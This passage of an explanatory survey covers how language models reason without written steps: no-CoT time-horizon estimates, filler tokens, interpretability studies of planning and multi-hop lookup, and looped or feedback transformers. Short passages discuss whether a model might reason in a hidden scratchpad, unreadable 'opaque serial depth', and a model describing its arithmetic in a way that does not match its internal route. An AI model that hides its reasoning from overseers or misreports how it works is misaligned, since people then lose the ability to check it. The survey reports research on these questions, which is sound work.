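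In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues applied this to models that answer without a chain of thought. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other fields. For each question they needed the average time a person would take with a calculator, paper and pencil. Some benchmarks included these times. For others the team ran small trials with people, and for the rest they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times from examples.

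They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. In a convenient form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

where h is the time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the value of s. The fit first subtracts what a model would score by guessing, so 25% on questions with four options counts as nothing.

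GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019. Both figures are uncertain. When the researchers recalculated them 10,000 times on random resamples of the data, the doubling time ranged from 167 to 691 days and GPT-5.5's horizon from under a minute to about an hour.

The team also measured difficulty without using human times. They gave each question to o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight times and recorded the fewest tokens of written reasoning it needed to succeed. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could immediately answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and that figure had doubled every 437 days. The two measures give similar trends, which is some reassurance that the result was not produced by the estimated human times.

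An earlier study of software tasks, which allowed written reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long. Ward and colleagues explain that the two trends separated after GPT-4, when most of the progress came from written reasoning.

A three-minute horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may spend a different amount of time and follow different steps. For example, a person with a pencil spends a long time copying and checking digits, which may take a network very little computation. The horizon is also an imperfect measure of reasoning because, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, the suite includes some factual recall questions.

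### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

After Astra's release, the same team ran it on 37 of the benchmarks. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimate a time horizon of 8 minutes to 1 hour and think 15 to 40 minutes is most likely. Their earlier trend had predicted about 7 minutes for 2028.

The range depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks, so the data barely show where its success begins to fall. Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives h = 2.5 hours and s = 0.276, which makes the curve extremely flat. The formula then predicts that Astra can immediately solve 80% of tasks that take a person one minute, but also 35% of those that take 24 hours, which is very hard to believe.

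The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the estimate down from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. They also tried other numbers of imaginary benchmarks. Here are the results when the shortest of them has two-hour tasks:

| Hypothetical benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
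| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The assumption hardly affects the lower end, but it accounts for almost all of the upper end. In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the researchers defended it by pointing out that Astra does badly on some quite short puzzles, so there are presumably very long tasks it could not do at all. One reader agreed that benchmarks made of such tasks could exist, but thought Astra might well solve 60% of tasks that take two to four hours. This reader would say only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. The objection seems fair, because failing on some long benchmarks doesn't mean failing on all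 of them.

The time at which Astra has an 80% success rate is much less sensitive to the assumption. It is 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them. This figure is probably more useful for anyone who wants to know what the model can do fairly dependably without writing.

### Large and small gains

GPT-5.5's interval reaches up to about an hour, so the two horizons overlap and are not enough on their own to show that Astra is better. The scores on individual benchmarks are much stronger evidence. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points, though the gains were very uneven.

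| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. KenKen is a puzzle like sudoku, but with arithmetic. One way to read the table is that Astra has become much better at applying a chain of steps, but only a little better at search, where a solver tries a number, runs into a contradiction and goes back. Nwadike and colleagues' stricter definition of reasoning requires this kind of search. Chess puzzles don't fit this reading very well, since people solve them by trying out moves. Perhaps Astra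 recognises many of the positions.

On the lookup test, Astra followed chains of up to ten links without error, although it usually failed at six steps in the Einstein question. The difference probably comes from where the facts are. If all the links are in the prompt, the network can combine neighbouring links in parallel, as with the cups, so ten links need only four rounds. If the facts are in the weights, the network can't look up Belgrade's airport until it has worked out that the city is Belgrade.

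This unevenness makes any single horizon hard to interpret. Astra's horizon is about 15 seconds on KenKen, a minute and a half on sudoku and 24 minutes on competition mathematics. Across the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, the median is 2 to 3 minutes, close to the overall figure for GPT-5.5. That comparison understates Astra's performance, though, because the median leaves out all the benchmarks on which Astra was nearly perfect.

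OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an independent measurement by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result is roughly in line with the 24-minute estimate, which has an interval of 17 to 41 minutes. AISI had little time for its tests, and it warned that its own estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

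### Filler tokens

Written reasoning gives a model a record of intermediate results and extra positions at which to compute. Filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens such as dots, provide only the extra positions. Balesni and colleagues recount that Pfau and colleagues trained models in 2024 to solve reasoning tasks with filler tokens in place of written steps. The models learned to do this, but they were hard to train and needed a particular mixture of examples with and without written reasoning.

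Astra benefits from filler with no further training. The team behind the horizon estimate added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N to the end of each question. Because these numbers were part of the prompt, Astra could not use them to write anything down. On competition mathematics, where it scored 77% without filler, accuracy rose as follows:

| Filler tokens | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
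|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 10.0 to 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 | 9.4 to 13.9 |

The 12-point gain cut Astra's errors by about half. The prompts with filler also contained an extra sentence of instructions, but that sentence can't explain why 500 filler tokens helped so much more than 10. The gain stops growing somewhere between 100 and 500 tokens.

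As the theorems on padding showed, blank tokens add room for parallel work but no depth, so Astra could already perform a long enough chain of steps for at least some of the mathematics problems it had missed. It may have needed room to try several approaches at once or to hold more partial results, but accuracy scores alone can't show which.

Filler tokens helped less on other tests. Five hundred added 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and a thousand added 4.5 on a test called Hash, where Astra scored only 20% without filler. On a set of strategy questions with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points, but most of the loss disappeared at 500. Nobody seems to know why. Adding filler to the Einstein question would be an interesting test, because theory suggests that it should help much less there than in mathematics.

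### Contamination, settings and hidden reasoning

Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, and therefore wrote new questions. These make contamination an unlikely explanation for the results on long chains of facts, but they don't rule it out for the mathematics results. Competition problems circulate widely, and contamination may have made both estimates too high even though they agree.

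The filler experiment is weaker evidence against memorisation than it might seem. A model that has memorised an answer shouldn't need 500 extra tokens to produce it, but *Thinking to Recall* found that extra tokens can help models recall plain facts too.

Astra and GPT-5.5 were tested under slightly different conditions. Astra received a new system prompt telling it to answer by immediate recall, which its testers found helpful, and it answered each question once, while GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times with some randomness. The testers doubt that these differences matter much. A better prompt might have raised GPT-5.5's scores, but it could hardly have raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 1% to 55%. Ward and colleagues point out that answering instantly is unusual for a model trained to reason in writing, so all these scores may underestimate what the layers can do.

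An answer of more than one token can also serve as working memory, so the team kept six benchmarks with longer answers separate. Including them raises Astra's estimated horizon from 19 to 25 minutes, so longer answers don't account for most of the result. The answer to the Einstein question is a single word, which leaves no room for the intermediate steps.

A more worrying possibility is that Astra writes reasoning that users never see. OpenAI's interface reports the number of reasoning tokens, and it reported zero for all of Subramani's runs and for all of the roughly 71,000 runs in the filler experiment. OpenAI sells the model, and outsiders can't check this number directly, but the pattern of errors supports it. People who know the facts could answer the Einstein question in under two minutes. A model with a hidden scratchpad would presumably not get it wrong in 16 runs out of 20, or benefit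 much from a list of numbers at the end of the prompt.

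## What happens inside the network before an answer

GPT-6 Astra usually got the five-step version of the Einstein question right, but its score doesn't show whether its layers went from Ulm to the Danube to Belgrade or took a route nobody has thought of. To find out how a network reaches an answer, researchers read and change its activations, the numbers its layers produce. This requires access to the activations, so the most detailed studies of commercial models come from the companies that own the models.

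### Probing, patching and attribution graphs

In probing, researchers collect activations from many runs and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. For example, a probe might predict from middle-layer activations whether a question is about Vienna. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

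Activation patching, which Li and colleagues used on the cups problem, tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers save an activation from a run on one input, insert it at the same layer and position in a run on another, and let the remaining layers continue. If the answer changes, it depended on something in that activation. The two inputs should differ in only one important detail, because otherwise many activations will differ and researchers won't be able to link the result to a particular detail.

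Attribution graphs try to map the whole route from prompt to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so the team trained a more readable network to imitate Claude's feed-forward parts. This second network has 30 million features. Few are active at any one time, and many match a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features strengthened or weakened which others.

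The graph describes the imitation, which doesn't match Claude exactly. It also takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why one position attended to another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in Claude itself. They found satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

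### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it worked out the state first:

1. They looked for an intermediate state. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. Both groups then made "Austin" more likely.
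2. They suppressed parts of the route in Claude itself. With the Dallas features suppressed, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals.
3. They made a swap. The same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas gave them the features for California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed Texas and activated California, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

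The last step is the most convincing because Dallas was still in the prompt. The upper layers apparently took whatever U.S. state they received and looked up its capital.

The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, and Claude used both routes in the same forward pass. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The interventions were also forceful. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, and they sometimes needed an even stronger push to replace Texas with something other than a US state.

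### Words the model is ready to say

One well-chosen sentence about Texas can't show how often a model works this way. In July 2026 another Anthropic team tested many more prompts on newer models with a simpler tool. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns that make a model ready to say a certain word, whether or not it ever says it. For each layer ℓ they computed

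J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer and position t′, which is either t or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer. Averaging over a thousand varied prompts removes effects specific to a single context. Combining J_ℓ with the step that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly along the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" at that position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

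On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the spider and ant directions the activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

h′ = h + (c_spider − c_ant) · (v_ant − v_spider)

The v's are the two directions and the c's are the amounts. Everything else in the activation stayed the same, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

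On 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have used the concept before it had the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps worked only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the answer "6". The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut, or the lens may have captured the concept badly, since it has directions only for single tokens.

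These directions make up a small part of what the network represents. Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split each representation into the part that a few lens directions could express, typically 10 to 15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the rest from acting through the lens directions.

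A further experiment shows that reading activations isn't enough to tell which information a model uses for a task. The model read a Spanish passage, and the lens showed "Spanish" whichever task came with it. When the task was to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping Spanish for French in the activations changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. A probe for the language would presumably have succeeded in both cases, but only naming the author depended on the representation it would have detected.

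The team then removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. In the heaviest version, two-hop accuracy dropped to almost zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely fell. Accuracy on school math problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written text holds intermediate results that these directions would otherwise carry.

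The paper compares these directions to the "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness makes selected information available to many processes in the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they discussed the work with Anthropic while the paper was still changing, and that the changes were partly a response to their questions. This was useful scrutiny but not a replication, although *J-Space*, an online walk-through of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. The evidence about intermediate concepts comes from the swaps and doesn't depend on whether the comparison with the brain is good.

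### Rhymes chosen ahead

Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for possible rhymes active before it started writing a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

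The candidate words also affected the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" before "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude used different wording that led to "habit". They also activated a feature for "green" while suppressing the two candidates, testing one position at a time. This changed the last word only at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

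This plan exists only in the activations at the line break and reaches later positions through the cache, so nobody can read it in the transcript.

Claude may not always plan like this. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether Claude had no plan in the others or their tool missed it. Gurnee and colleagues used a different method and found the same kind of planning in a newer model, Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a first line ending in "night", and it planned to rhyme with "fight". When they swapped the planned "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap had already affected the word before the rhyme.

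### Chess without search

Planning a rhyme means choosing one word and writing towards it. In chess, a player has to consider how the opponent will reply, and conventional programs do this by searching through possible continuations. Two 2024 studies examined networks that play without such a search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human chess games. It learned from 15.3 billion estimates made by Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program. To choose a move, a simple program ran the network on each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and played the one with the highest prediction. The program compared the predictions, but nothing outside the network examined the moves that might follow.

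The system reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied the training data. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training set. But playing strength alone doesn't show whether the network learned to look ahead or learned a huge number of rules about what good positions look like.

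In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with search. They used the network without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares like a token and chooses a move in one forward pass.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has no good reason to give up the knight. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. Then they patched activations from the changed board into the run on the original, one square and layer at a time.

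The altered square mattered most in the early layers. The destination of the third move (h4 in the example) became important in the middle layers, and the destination of the first move became important near the end. At layer 10, patching the third move's square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares reduced them by 0.55 on average. One attention head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, deleting that link, one of about 1.5 million, would have lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

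The evidence that the chess network Leela uses future moves is strong, but it comes from carefully selected positions and doesn't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary ones. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

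Later work extended and limited the finding. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead breaks down there or is overridden. It concludes that learned priors, or habits about which moves are usually good, override the look-ahead, so a network can contain a planning mechanism and still choose a move by habit.

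Some of the skill may not need look-ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another network that plays without search. In one position, it found the only drawing move by recognising a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break. Recognising a fortress may well be easier than calculating every way the opponent could try to break it.

### Addition by narrow rules

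A network may use many narrow rules that together happen to give the right answer, rather than the general method people expect. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes. One estimated that the result was near 92. The other used only the last digits, applying a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

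This differs from the school method of carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and apparently learned to add separately.

The rule about 6 and 9 was also useful in some surprising places. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the rule in the citation with the one for 9 and 9, Claude gave the year as 1998 instead. A narrow rule can therefore be part of a flexible procedure if other parts of the network activate it when it is needed.

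Adding 36 + 59 counts as reasoning under the looser definition, because Claude combines two intermediate results. The heuristics objection is more serious when a rule works only because of a coincidence in the examples. Lens swaps by Gurnee and colleagues succeeded with spiders and countries but often failed with number words, so that success doesn't extend to all the model's computation. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers in some way the lens doesn't detect.

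### Running out of layers

Gurnee and colleagues found that a chain of dependent steps took up most of a network's depth. They gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and numbered its layers on a scale from 0 to 100. The value 21 reached the top of the lens's list at around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. The three values had started to rise together much earlier, so the steps weren't strictly sequential, but there would still seem to be few layers left for a fourth step.

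If a model works out the first fact in a two-hop question only in its late layers, it might have no layers left to look up the second. But Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation for failures on these questions.

Logical deduction allows a cleaner test, because researchers can generate problems with proofs of any length. Suppose A and B are true, A and B together imply C, and C implies D. Then D has a proof of two steps. Deciding whether a statement follows from many such rules means searching a graph for a path. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small transformers on problems with up to 30 statements and proofs of up to six steps, then tested them on problems from a different generator.

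The first models learned shortcuts. In the training problems, for example, a statement that appeared often was more likely to be provable. Vompa and Tammet made three changes:

- They added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, so that counting words wouldn't help.
- They allowed each position in the problem to attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.
- They trained the same network both to answer at once and to write out the proof.

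The table gives the accuracy of networks with eight layers. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Network and way of answering | Familiar kind, up to 6 steps | New kind, up to 6 steps | New kind, 7 to 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, at once | 87.9% | 56.8% | 48.2% |
| All three changes, at once | 98.4% | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| All three changes, written proof | 99.9% | 97.4% | 87.1% |

The first row shows that high scores can be misleading. A network that scored 87.9% on familiar problems did barely better than guessing on problems from another generator. Adding only the paired problems lowered its score on the familiar kind to 55.7%, apparently because it had learned little besides the shortcuts.

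Very shallow networks failed even with all three changes. On six-step problems of the new kind, two-layer networks got 53% right and four-layer networks got 57%. Larger graphs, with up to 60 statements instead of 30, lowered the eight-layer network's score for immediate answers from 85.7% to 80.9% on proofs of up to six steps.

When Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, the gap between answering at once and writing out the proof closed for proofs of up to six steps, the longest in training. In the deeper networks, a probe could also identify more reliably which intermediate statements were provable, as one would expect if the network worked forward from the facts. But writing out the proof still worked better for longer proofs. The extra layers made the network dependable on the proof lengths it was trained on, but did not give it a procedure that it could extend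 to longer ones.

These were small networks trained on artificial problems, with labels that marked which tokens were facts and which were rules. A large language model is trained on far more varied text and might generalise better. The probe is also weaker evidence than a swap, and Vompa and Tammet warn that a network may have learned more than one method.

### Does one module do the reasoning?

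If a model reasons in its layers, one part of each layer may do most of the reasoning. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, propose that this part is the output projection, the matrix that converts attention's weighted averages into the vector added to the residual stream.

Researchers compared ordinary models with versions trained further on worked solutions. In models with 14 and 32 billion weights, the output projection had changed at least twice as much as any other module. The researchers then transplanted the output projections from a reasoning-trained model with 1.5 billion weights into its ordinary version. The ordinary model had solved 2 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With the transplanted projections it solved 6, while the reasoning-trained model solved 7. Transplanting the other attention matrices or the feed-forward parts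 instead reduced the score to zero.

The transplant stopped working at 7 billion weights, where it made the answers longer but no better. Shao and Wu suspect a mismatch with other parts of the network, so for larger models they trained selected modules in place and left the rest unchanged. These are the results for a model with 32 billion weights:

| Modules trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
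|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Token input and output only | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, plus output projection | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus all attention matrices | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training just the output projections, which contain only about 5% of the weights, gave much of the improvement in mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it gave only about a third of the improvement from training all the weights.

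These runs don't show that the output projection does most of the reasoning. None of them trained the feed-forward parts while leaving the output projection alone, so training another module might have worked just as well. The unchanged modules also kept working, and the original model already solved 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems. Training may only have adjusted how the network uses abilities that were already spread across it.

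Shao and Wu also disabled modules one at a time in the 32-billion-weight model. Without the output projections in layers 5 to 30, the model could still hold a sensible conversation, but damage to the feed-forward parts made it produce nonsense. They judged conversation, mainly on a single example, so this test can't show that the model had lost its ability to reason. The mathematics scores come from models that wrote long solutions. In the small model, the transplant raised the average answer length from 2,421 to 5,418 tokens, and some of the gain in score may have come from the extra writing.

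## Networks that loop through their layers

Extra layers made Vompa and Tammet's small networks more reliable when answering immediately, but every ordinary layer needs its own weights. A looped transformer adds depth by running its existing layers again. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, sends every token through its 22 layers twice, which makes it as deep as an ordinary 44-layer network.

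### What repeats and what carries over

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, give a compact definition. For each token, the network runs the same block of layers u several times:

hₗ₊₁ = u(hₗ, Cₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector that enters loop l, and Cₗ holds the keys and values computed for earlier tokens during their own loop l. The network outputs a token only after the last loop.

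The cache Cₗ has a separate part for each loop. A token can read what earlier tokens stored in their second loop only during its own second loop, although those results already exist during its first. The network starts each new token from that token's input vector, and only the chosen token and the cached keys and values carry over, as in an ordinary transformer. Nanbeige4.2-3B therefore behaves like a 44-layer network whose upper half has the same weights as its lower half.

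Looping reduces the memory needed for weights, but not the computation or the cache memory. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved its size but made the model worse. Some kinds of sharing would also change what the network can do. If a token's first loop could read what an earlier token computed in its last loop, those results would feed back into the first layers, and a chain of unwritten steps could continue through the whole text.

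Designs differ in which layers they repeat. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025, has two opening layers, a block of four that repeats, and two closing layers. At the start of every loop, the block also receives the output of the opening layers, so it doesn't have to preserve the input itself. Loopie, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Loop the Loopies!*, repeats each layer before going on to the next, so three layers run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3.

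Looped networks use different rules for when to stop. Nanbeige always makes two passes. In the Universal Transformer of 2018, a small trained function gives a halting probability for each position after each loop, and a position stops once its probabilities add up to more than a set threshold. Huginn can stop when two successive loops give nearly the same prediction for the next token. Ouro, a 2025 model from ByteDance, has a trained exit gate, but Raschka found that the released code runs all four loops before it selects an output, so an early exit saves no computation.

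### Passing the final vector to the next token

A token carries very little of what the network computed before choosing it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind it contains thousands of numbers. The cache keeps many other results, but *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer's result can be read only by higher layers at later positions. To process a deep layer's result further, starting again from the bottom layer, the model must write it out as tokens or recompute it.

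Continuous latent thought removes this restriction by feeding the final vector back in place of a token. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, the model makes several such passes before going back to writing text. Each pass uses a new position, whereas a looped transformer does its extra work at one position before writing a token.

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the token and adds the vector. Its next input is

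u = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where h is the final vector, e is the input vector for the chosen token, and W_H and W_G are trained matrices. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each number in the transformed vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for a generated token.

Training these networks is harder because each input depends on the final vector from the position before it, so the positions in a training text can't all be processed in parallel as they are in an ordinary transformer. Wang and colleagues approximate this dependence with repeated passes over the whole text. They run an ordinary pass, shift the final vectors one position to the right, combine them with the tokens and run the network again. When they trained with at most two passes, the network became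 unstable after further passes. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches kept it stable for at least 30 passes.

They trained models with a billion weights and could switch the feedback on or off without changing the weights. The table shows percentage scores after instruction tuning for a model trained on 400 billion tokens and for two ordinary transformers.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | On, prompt read twice | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
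|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. Switching on the feedback raised all four scores by between 0.7 and 3.6 points. The model was also trained without feedback, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the lower scores without it. The extra training passes took as much computation as another 200 billion tokens, so the ordinary 400-billion-token model is too weak a comparison. But the feedback model, processing the prompt twice, also beat the trillion-token model, which took more computation to train, on three of the four tests. This is encouraging evidence at equal compute, though some of the margins are small and nobody knows whether they would hold in a much larger model.

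Wang and colleagues state that feedback doesn't increase the depth of the computation as the text grows. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless places the full-bandwidth transformer among the designs with very large unreadable depth. Both claims are right, because opaque serial depth counts only the steps between one readable token and the next, and feedback adds a chain of vectors about as long as the chain of written tokens, with nothing readable in between.

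Feedback also slows rebuilding the cache from the saved text, because an exact rebuild has to process the generated tokens one by one. Wang and colleagues tried a parallel approximation on four solutions of about 420 tokens each. After three passes, the rebuilt cache gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions.

If the vectors carry intermediate results, the model should need to write less. Before instruction tuning, the version trained on 200 billion tokens often wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems, but the effect weakened after tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuning examples, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to write out every step again. Raschka adds that the team didn't check whether adding layers would also shorten the solutions.

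Two later papers vary the design. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) adds the previous vector to the token's vector instead of using the token as a gate. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also passes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, which gives lower layers access to more of the previous token's computation.

### More loops at answering time

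Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens, varying the number of loops at random so that whoever runs the model can choose the number. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, but further loops still helped on GSM8K and HumanEval, which usually require more steps. Huginn can also write out its reasoning, in which case the loops add computation before each written token.

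A model that could make good use of more loops than it was trained with could reason more without further training, but the evidence for language models is discouraging. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, review the results for Huginn and Ouro and conclude that extra loops help within the range used in training. When they trained a loop into an already trained model with 4 billion weights, accuracy fell further with each additional pass. Small looped networks trained on artificial tasks have sometimes handled longer inputs than those used in training, so the limit may come from how people train the large ones.

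Extra loops can stop helping even when a model has been trained to use them. In *LoopMTP* (2026), prediction of ordinary text kept improving up to nine loops, the largest number reported, but results for question answering, mathematics and code were best at seven and slightly worse at nine.

### Looping against an ordinary network of equal compute

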